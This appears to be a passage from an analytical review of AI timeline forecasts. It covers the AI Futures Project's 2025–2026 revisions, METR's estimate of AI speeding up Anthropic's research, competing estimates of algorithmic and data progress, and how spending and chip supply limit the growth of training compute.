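When the team scored the scenario in February 2026, AI's speed-up of research was one of the weakest results, at about 17% of the predicted level. The scenario seemed to have been right about hardware but to have greatly overestimated how much AI would help to build its successors.

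### Several inputs

The team had already reached a similar view when it released its next model, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. This model uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute full automation of coding would require, rather than extending them by calendar date as before. It extends METR's trend to the time horizon that a forecaster thinks full automation would take and calculates the effective compute at that point. It then simulates how quickly a leading company would reach that level.

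The simulation has four main inputs. Training compute raises effective compute directly. The other three improve software: experiment compute, coding labour, and what the team calls research taste, or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. As AI improves, it adds to the coding labour, so researchers can set up experiments faster, but they still have to wait for chips to run them. Later, AI also improves the choice of experiments, so the same chips produce more progress.

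The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the superhuman AI researcher, which matches the research taste of the best human researcher and makes all human researchers unnecessary. After that, progress depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If it does, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last, even on a fixed stock of chips. If it doesn't, the acceleration fades, and in some simulations AI reaches superintelligence only after the company obtains more compute.

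The team assumed that compute and the research workforce would grow more slowly in later years, as companies ran into limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruitment. AI Futures Project gives this as one reason for the forecasts' long tail. Lifland's median was mid-2032, but his 90th percentile was 2085, because a simulation that doesn't reach the milestone during the years of rapid growth may take decades longer to reach it.

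According to the AI Futures Project, software supplies most of the progress towards AGI in most of the model's simulations. The model has no separate input for data and assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland guessed that modelling data separately would delay the dates a little, which was one reason he put his own median later than late 2030, the date the model gave with his settings. His main reason was that the model probably contained undiscovered mistakes.

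The old model had put the superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, and the new one put it in about 2032. The team attributed the change mostly to better modelling of AI's contribution to research, rather than to new evidence. The team now expected AI to speed up research much less before it could automate all coding. The new forecast clashed with Kokotajlo's sense that full automation of coding was less than five years away, but he decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model.

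### The revisions of April and August 2026

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks and added the latest models, and both changes pointed to faster growth. Both had estimated that the horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo lowered to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the 80% horizon he required from three years to one.

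In a simple extrapolation from three hours, about the best 80% horizon that April, Kokotajlo's faster doubling alone brings the date forward by about 16 months, and his lower requirement alone by about nine.

By August the team had grown dissatisfied with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew which horizon, if any finite one, would correspond to an Automated Coder, and that people still disagreed about the shape of the curve. They added two other ways to set the requirement, one using AI companies' revenue and the other using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They preferred uplift and, because an uplift of 1 means no help, assumed that the amount above 1 grows exponentially.

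Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2×, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20×. The amount above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives a date of May 2028.

This method has a clearer endpoint than a time horizon, but its starting value was very uncertain. A METR study measured an uplift of between 1.04× and 1.2×, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, asked in April, estimated 4× on average. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers, the method gives spring 2030 when starting from 1.04× and September 2027 when starting from 4×.

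In the full model, the three ways of setting the requirement gave similar dates, which the team found mildly encouraging. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was now November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The team also corrected a fault that Davidson's takeoff model seems to share. In the program, a company must now train a new model before it can benefit from better software, which makes extremely fast takeoffs less likely.

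### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, was the first close look by outsiders at how much AI was speeding up a leading developer. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined records of unreleased models, but did not get to try the models. They estimated that AI roughly doubled the pace (1.3 to 3 times), but this estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

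The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about how difficulty is spread across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which may make the later rise look steeper than it is.

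Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. The published reasons for crediting AI are mostly anecdotal. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried many more ideas, but another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The staff did not agree on AI's share.

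The rest of the case depends on evidence that Anthropic redacted, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR wrote that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The 80% is therefore the judgement of a few people who have seen the evidence, and nobody else can check it.

Anthropic's own estimates provide some support. In August the company reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report had a central estimate just below a twofold speedup, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold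 for automated research. Those models predate the AI Futures Project's August forecast.

### The November revision

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which follows if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. The estimated speed-up was about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although AI's help with research had been far behind it in February.

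All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if companies do not deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The table shows the medians across all the revisions.

| Published | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027–28 |
| December 2025 | Superhuman coder | about 2032 |
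| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo November 2027, Lifland January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The last step is larger than it looks because the milestone became harder. In August, Lifland did not expect AI to automate coding until 2030. Three months later, he expected it to also replace the researchers by the end of 2027.

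Lifland and colleagues reached the new date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's record of how many research tasks it had automated gave late 2027, and extending the productivity gains its staff reported gave mid-2028. They also reran the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulations in which AI sped up progress by 1.7× in November 2026. Half of those produced a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2× in May 2026, because AI's contribution grew less steeply in those simulations.

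The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they draw heavily on information from a single company. The filtered result is especially fragile because it relies on simulations that were very unlikely under the model, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish why the model had been wrong. If the model's structure is at fault, the simulations that match November's figure may still be wrong about 2027.

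The forecast is also sensitive to METR's estimate. If Anthropic were progressing at 1.4 times its old pace, which is the estimate when other companies' models are included, the same 80% share would mean that AI sped up progress by about 1.3×. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15× and 1.3× this year, so that would not have been very surprising.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction, but not always as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thought people should have changed their minds months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration all along.

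### An error in one input

The AI Futures Model did not depend on one hardware trend, the mistake that had spoiled Cotra's forecast. It treated software as the main source of progress and allowed for research speeding up further research. If the November figures are right, its dates were still wrong by years because of the one input that nobody outside the companies could measure well. The team had lowered that input in December 2025, when it moved its forecast for the superhuman coder back to 2032. Kokotajlo's intuition, which he had set aside in favour of the model, now looks closer to the truth.

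Keeping the inputs separate did make the error easier to isolate, because Lifland and colleagues could change AI's contribution and leave compute alone.

It is still unclear how much the new dates depend on compute continuing to grow. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) called METR's findings a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards with a fixed stock of chips.

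## Software progress: algorithms and data

Software progress has moved forecast dates more than any other input, and it has the weakest measurements behind it. Cotra and Davidson both assumed about 1.3× a year, and raising that to 3× moves Cotra's date from about 2050 to the mid-2030s. Chip makers publish the speed of their chips, but researchers have to infer the rate of software progress from finished models, and their estimates for language models range from about 1.6× to 60× a year.

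### Fixing a level of performance

The basic way to measure algorithmic progress is to choose a level of performance and track how much training compute the most efficient model needs to reach it over time. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) applied this method to image classifiers, training later networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. Their result is now mainly of historical interest. Cotra started from their 44-fold saving, which came from EfficientNet, a 2019 network that made 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and used half as many operations on each pass.

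The measured gain depended on small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and the gain would have been 30-fold if its developers had stopped there. Adjusting how quickly the later networks learned often raised their measured efficiency by two to four times. Progress also differed between tasks, with a 61-fold gain in machine translation in three years.

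Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the performance level chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while that needed for 88% halved every 20 days. Very few models had reached the higher level, so a single efficient new model could make the estimated rate very high.

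Hernandez and Brown also defined effective compute, which measures how far 2012 methods would have had to be scaled up to match the largest systems of 2018. They multiplied OpenAI's estimate of a 300,000-fold rise in training compute by a 25-fold software gain and got a 7.5-million-fold increase. They thought the 25-fold figure was probably too low, because their method counts gains only after a system first reaches the chosen level of performance, and so misses the ideas that made that level possible.

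For language models, Ho and colleagues replaced retraining with statistics in 2024. They began with a known relation between a model's errors, its number of parameters N and the amount of text D that it learns from:

error = floor + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

The floor is the error that no model can remove, and α and β set how quickly errors fall as the model and its training data grow. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods make each parameter and each word of training text more effective by a constant percentage every year. They fitted the equation to 231 models, and the best fit gave their estimate of software progress, about 3× a year.

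Compounding that rate over about a decade gives their widely quoted 22,000-fold gain, but the largest gain between any two models in their data was less than half that. They also warned that the method covers only pretraining and cannot separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, also points out that the equation treats all developers as equally skilled in any given year. If the most skilled ones can produce a leading model with less data, data will look less useful than it is, and the fit will attribute to time improvements that came from data. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Because the method divides by β to find the rate of progress, Whitfill's first-pass calculation was that they had overstated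 the rate about ninefold. That would reduce 3× a year to about 1.13×.

Whitfill did not put much weight on the ninefold figure because the two values of β could differ for other reasons. The bias could also run in the opposite direction if the companies with the best methods also collect the most data. In his simulations, a true rate of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% or 93%, depending on which pattern held.

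### Newer estimates

Models soon score close to 100% on any one test, which makes it hard to track a fixed level of performance for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models whose tests overlap with theirs. The main estimate of software progress, 6× a year, relies heavily on 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama, which the paper uses to estimate how much compute alone improves a model.

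A higher figure came from MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimated how quickly developers can match an existing model with less compute. For each score on a widely used index, he drew a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed fell 16× a year on the median line and about 60× on a weighted average. Two Chinese models seemed to support this. Qwen3-30B-A3B came seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the compute, a rate of 40× a year. After considering other evidence, Scher settled on 20× a year.

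One reader objected that wasteful models such as xAI's Grok 3 had set the starting points, making almost any later model look efficient. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama model, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the reader withdrew that part of the criticism. However, the individual lines in the main analysis ranged from about 2× to 30,000× a year, and the steepest still fell about 3,000× a year without Grok 3. Many lines passed through only a few models.

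A more basic objection is that catching up is easier than advancing. A developer can train a small model on a larger model's answers, a technique called distillation, and later models may also have had more training on the tests themselves. Scher did not want to exclude distillation, because it does help developers catch up. His estimate is therefore useful for predicting how soon others can copy an existing model, but much less useful for predicting when human-level AI will arrive, since nobody can distil a model that does not exist yet.

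Anson Ho, who led both studies cited here under his name, reviewed the literature for Epoch AI in 2026. His best guess for software progress across all stages of training was 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×.

| Estimate | What it covers | Compute saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | not given |
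| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Language models on 38 benchmarks | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with older language models | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best guess for all training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The ranges are so wide mainly because the data are poor. The estimates require a release date, a capability score and a training compute estimate for each model, and leading companies often keep their training compute secret. Benchmarks saturate too quickly to connect models released many years apart. Post-training is the worst gap, because developers now do a lot of it but publish little about the resources it takes. The only company figure Ho found was an informal one from Anthropic of 3× a year, given without any reasoning.

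Ho still thought a rate of several times a year was likely, because different methods and some direct comparisons supported it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. That implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

If training compute keeps growing 5× a year, closing a gap of six orders of magnitude takes 6 years with software improving 2× a year, 3.5 years at 10× and 2.5 years at 50×. But a higher estimate of software progress does not bring every forecast forward. Aschenbrenner judged the size of the next jump in ability by the size of the last one. If software improved faster than he thought between GPT-2 and GPT-4, that jump covered more orders of magnitude, and the next would need more too. The forecast date moves closer only if software has sped up since then, or if the forecaster set the requirement in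 some other way, as Cotra did from estimates of the brain's computation.

### Algorithms or data

A rate of 10× a year implies a millionfold gain over the roughly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho found it hard to believe that differences in the models' design could explain a gain that large.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, has argued that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better data. GPT-2 learned from web pages with little filtering. Developers now filter text carefully, pay experts to write worked answers, and use AI to generate examples of the tasks they want a model to do. Millidge points out that the Qwen3 models have almost the same design as Llama 2 but perform far better. Spending on data also fits his account: the supplier Surge AI earns more than $1 billion a year. So do experiments in distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger "teacher"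 model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute.

Millidge argued mostly from experience, and companies could be spending billions on data without getting most of their progress from it. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the question directly. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained the combinations at up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while the same switch in recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data supplied about two-thirds of the gain.

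Together, the two changes improved efficiency 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying their separate gains would give 44-fold, so a forecaster who measures each improvement alone and multiplies the results will overestimate progress.

The experiment may exaggerate the role of data at larger scales. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity, so the quality of their training data matters a great deal, whereas a large model can train on mediocre text without much harm. They also think new model designs were mainly useful for keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which a small experiment cannot show. On the other hand, they left out synthetic data and expert-written material, which are central to Millidge's argument.

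Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tried to work out what the various estimates count. He admitted that he had no experience training language models, but guessed that improvements to the core learning method, apart from the Transformer itself, had added up to less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. He treated separately three other kinds of progress that an efficiency rate describes badly: techniques that let models handle longer inputs, code tuned to each generation of chips, and methods such as reasoning training that give models new abilities.

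Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 GPT-2 cost seven years earlier. He suggested that cheaper hardware could explain 6× of this fall, better learning methods 5×, better-tuned code 2.5× and better data 8×. These figures are guesses that multiply to the right total. If his hardware figure is right, software improved about 100-fold, or 1.9× a year, well below Ho's best guess for leading models.

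Some estimates may also count hardware twice. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4× a year. Byrnes found this hard to reconcile with the published record and offered a possible explanation. Suppose a company buys more chips but, because they are hard to connect, can use only 40% of their speed instead of 60%. Its engineers then get back to 60%. The company may record this as a 1.5× gain from better methods, but multiplying that gain by the growth in chips counts the same improvement twice.

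### How long better data can last

Few of the forecasts model data as a separate driver. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives three ways a data shortage could slow progress. Developers may need more of the kinds of data they already have, their data may demonstrate skills poorly, or it may not cover some skills at all. For instance, plenty of code is available, but there are few records of how a good researcher decides which experiment to run.

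Improvements in data quality may be the hardest to sustain. So far developers have mostly extracted skills that people already have, by filtering out bad text or hiring experts to demonstrate good work. Once a model is better than the experts, its developer will have to create better examples than any that exist. Forethought expects this to cause a one-time slowdown but not to stop progress. Reinforcement learning can already teach a model to do better than its human examples, and checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Forethought also acknowledges that the slowdown may be small if progress has not slowed in fields where data is already close to expert level.

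Better data can also depend on compute that the usual estimates leave out. Developers who use a large model to write training examples for a small one normally count only the compute used to train the small model. The saving then looks like pure software progress, although training the large model took a great deal of hardware. If a forecast held compute fixed, some of this gain would disappear, because the largest model available as a teacher would stop getting larger.

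### Gains that grow with scale

The usual formula for effective compute treats a software gain as the same for every training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested this assumption. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design that was standard for language before 2017, at a range of sizes on the same text.

The Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew as training compute rose. Epoch AI reports that in the first version of the results, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. In a revised version, the figures are 7.9 and 29. According to the fitted curves, training with ten times as much compute removes about 19% of a Transformer's avoidable errors and about 14% of an LSTM's.

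Part of measured software progress would not have happened if compute had stayed the same. Researchers invented the Transformer in 2017, but its advantage over the LSTM kept growing because companies kept training larger models. A study that compares models from different years will attribute this growing advantage to a series of new ideas.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1× a year. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers accounted for 352×, and correcting a mistaken rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text added another 3.7×. Both gains grow with scale, and together they make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. The other improvements they counted came to about 2.6×. At the small scales where they ran experiments, they could account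 for less than a 100-fold gain over the decade, even after adding other studies' estimates for data.

In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 10^23 FLOP, where the total gain passed 20,000-fold, but their largest Transformer runs used about 10^18 FLOP and their LSTM runs less than 10^17. Over that distance, small errors in the slopes have large effects. In the revised version, changing the difference between the two slopes by a quarter moves the total gain anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and have done little of that work for LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The measurements are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but weak evidence of its size in the biggest models.

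The estimated rate of efficiency improvement also depends on which older method researchers choose for comparison. One example is a series of Transformers that grow larger each year and all use mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency appears to improve about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays at about twice that of ordinary Transformers.

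*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses two simple formulas to show what is at stake. If A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, the usual assumption is

capability = A × T

so capability keeps rising with A even if T stops growing. An extreme alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min means the smaller of the two. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T. If compute stops growing, capability rises to T² and stays there. Nobody thinks the second formula is literally true, but the same data on A can support very different forecasts depending on which formula is closer.

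The size of experiments also affects which ideas researchers find. The mistaken rule about model size and text went uncorrected until 2022, partly because it did little harm in small models and partly because testing it took many expensive runs. If companies could not afford larger experiments, they might overlook methods that look useless at small sizes, and they would be more likely to adopt methods that stop working at large sizes. People who train leading models describe such failures as common.

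Some evidence points the other way. Ho points out that models improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than gains that need a larger training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) considers scale dependence only weak evidence that past software progress is a poor guide to the future.

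### Measuring every few months

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 26, 2026), Davidson argues that the problem is real but probably small. Davidson considers the case where AI does the research and the supply of chips stays roughly fixed, but the reasoning applies to any forecast in which compute stops growing. The distortion depends on how much compute grew between the invention of a method and the measurement of its benefit. That growth is enormous in a study that covers ten years, but very small when a company compares each new model with its previous one. Both of those models are also Transformers, so the old advantage over LSTMs drops out of the comparison.

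In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the gain appears to be about 3.3×. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a model with the new methods on only 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×.

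At 3.3× a year, software alone would close a gap of six orders of magnitude in about 11.5 years, and at 2.5× it would take about 15. Forethought's article on data suggests a larger slowdown, with progress perhaps half as fast if training compute stayed constant. Halving the rate on a logarithmic scale would extend the 11.5 years to 23. Neither figure comes from measurements of leading models.

Davidson's argument applies to the gains that companies measure for themselves, not to the published estimates for 2012 to 2023, which rest on comparisons across many years of growing compute. He is guessing at how companies measure those gains. He asks them to publish how well their newest methods work at last year's scale, which could settle much of the dispute.

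## Investment and chip supply

Rising budgets, more than better chips, have supplied most of the growth in training compute, both from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero and since 2020.

Spending matters less for the AI chip market as a whole, but it still accounts for more than half of the growth. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year, and

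1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5

which is the yearly growth that Epoch AI measures in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. The exact match is partly luck, because capital spending also pays for buildings, and some of it goes to data-centre leases and power contracts for later years, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out.

Chips improve fairly steadily, but a company can triple its budget one year and cut it the next. Budgets also cannot grow faster than the economy for long. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3% of US output. Four more years of 70% annual growth would bring it to about a quarter of today's US output.

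### Forecasts of the largest training run

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives median forecasts for 2024 of $35 million from superforecasters and $60 million from experts. It puts the yearly growth implied by the 2024 and 2050 forecasts at 6–11% for superforecasters and 6–20% for experts. The table assumes constant growth at these rates to estimate the cost in 2030, and also assumes constant growth for two models. For Cotra's model, it uses the rate in Hadshar's comparison, where spending doubles every 2.5 years.

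| Forecast | Starting figure | Implied cost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | $35 million in 2024 | $50–65 million |
| Experts, 2022 | $60 million in 2024 | $85–175 million |
| Epoch AI's interactive model, 2023 | $60 million in 2023 | $0.5–5.7 billion |
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion in 2025 | $4 billion |

OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released, including GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 accounted for only a fifth of that, it cost nearly three times what the superforecasters expected. Grok 4 cost about $500 million in 2025, more than the roughly $300 million the superforecasters had expected the largest run to cost in 2050.

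At the time, the forecasters seemed to have sensible reasons to expect spending to grow slowly. Training costs had stayed around $10 million for several years, and GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, while OpenAI's 2018 trend implied at least $200 million by 2021. Some forecasters cited the AI Impacts argument that the trend would soon exhaust the budgets of the largest companies. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or expected cheaper computing to make bigger budgets unnecessary. They were right that the 2018 trend had broken, but they mistook a pause in spending growth for the long-run rate. The tournament closed in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

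The superforecasters' differences from Cotra on chip prices and software progress nearly cancelled out. Between 2025 and 2040, the slower fall in chip prices they expected cuts effective compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude compared with Cotra's model, and their faster software progress adds back about 0.6. Nothing offset the difference in spending. Cotra's largest run in 2040 would cost about $64 billion and theirs about $130 million, a gap of about 2.7 orders of magnitude. This spending gap is why their answers delayed the median date in her model by about 40 years.

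Spending also made the largest difference when Hadshar put the tournament's answers into Epoch AI's 2023 model. The superforecasters' answers moved the median date from 2036 to 2065, and the experts' answers moved it to 2052.

Superforecasters also underestimated progress in AI itself. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on four AI benchmarks, while experts gave 24.6%. Across all resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

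Short-range extrapolation has worked well for spending too. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Economic theory has done worse. The GATE model, which calculates investment from expected returns, implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result that Epoch AI itself considers dubious.

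### Budgets and chips in late 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Since January, they have also raised their spending plans for the year.

| Company | 2026 budget, January | 2026 budget, October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
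| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so these budgets leave $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, about what they spent in the third. They may spend more, since they raised their budgets earlier in the year. Microsoft, however, cut its plan by $5 billion in October because other companies delivered data-centre capacity late.

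AI developers are increasing their spending faster than the cloud companies that supply them. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about 4× a year and OpenAI's about 3×, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Revenue helps pay for this. You and Bye (2026) estimate in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August.

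The supply of chips is growing more slowly than either developer's spending. It has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, well below the 6× of 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip set off a surge. Growth in a single quarter can differ greatly from these annual rates. The total computing power of the Google AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, because Broadcom shipped about 65% more chips and each was more powerful.

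### Why training runs cannot outgrow chip supply for long

The largest training run depends on the world's stock of chips in the following way:

chips in the run = world's chips × developer's share × share of the developer's chips used in the run

If the world's chips grow 2.5× a year and the compute in the largest run grows 5×, the product of the two shares, neither of which can exceed 100%, must double every year unless runs get longer or use chips more efficiently.

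Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, if they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. If the world total grew only as fast as chip sales, 2.5× a year, they would need all of the world's AI compute in less than three and a half years.

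The share of research compute that goes to final training runs is also limited. OpenAI spent about a tenth of its research compute budget on final training runs in 2024. If compute for final runs grew 5× a year and total research compute grew 2.5×, final runs would use all of it within three and a half years, leaving nothing for experiments. If research compute grew 4× a year instead, that would take about ten years.

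Once both shares stop rising, the largest run can grow only as fast as the world's chip supply. The table starts from GPT-6 Astra, which used nearly 10^27 FLOP in September 2026.

| What the largest run keeps pace with | Growth per year | Largest run at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own trend since 2020 | 5× | 9 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Recent growth of OpenAI's computing capacity | 4× | 4 × 10^29 FLOP |
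| AI chip sales | 2.5× | 5 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Chip performance per dollar, with flat budgets | 1.49× | 5 × 10^27 FLOP |

The first and third rows differ by a factor of 19, or nearly two years of growth at the old pace. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that chip supply would allow a training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, the same as the first row, with a range from 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. The last row is somewhat pessimistic for the first few years, because companies that spend the same amount on chips each year still add to their stock.

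Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have used up the spare chips, world AI spending would have to more than double every year to keep their compute growing 4× a year. It considers this feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### Longer waits for larger projects

In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argue that compute growth will slow before budgets reach a limit. They estimate how long a developer must wait between planning a project and using it.

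| Developer's investment in compute | What it has to wait for | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

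On these figures, every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see whether it makes money, and then decide on the next. Compute would then grow 3.2× a year if each tenfold round took two years, and 1.8× a year if each took four.

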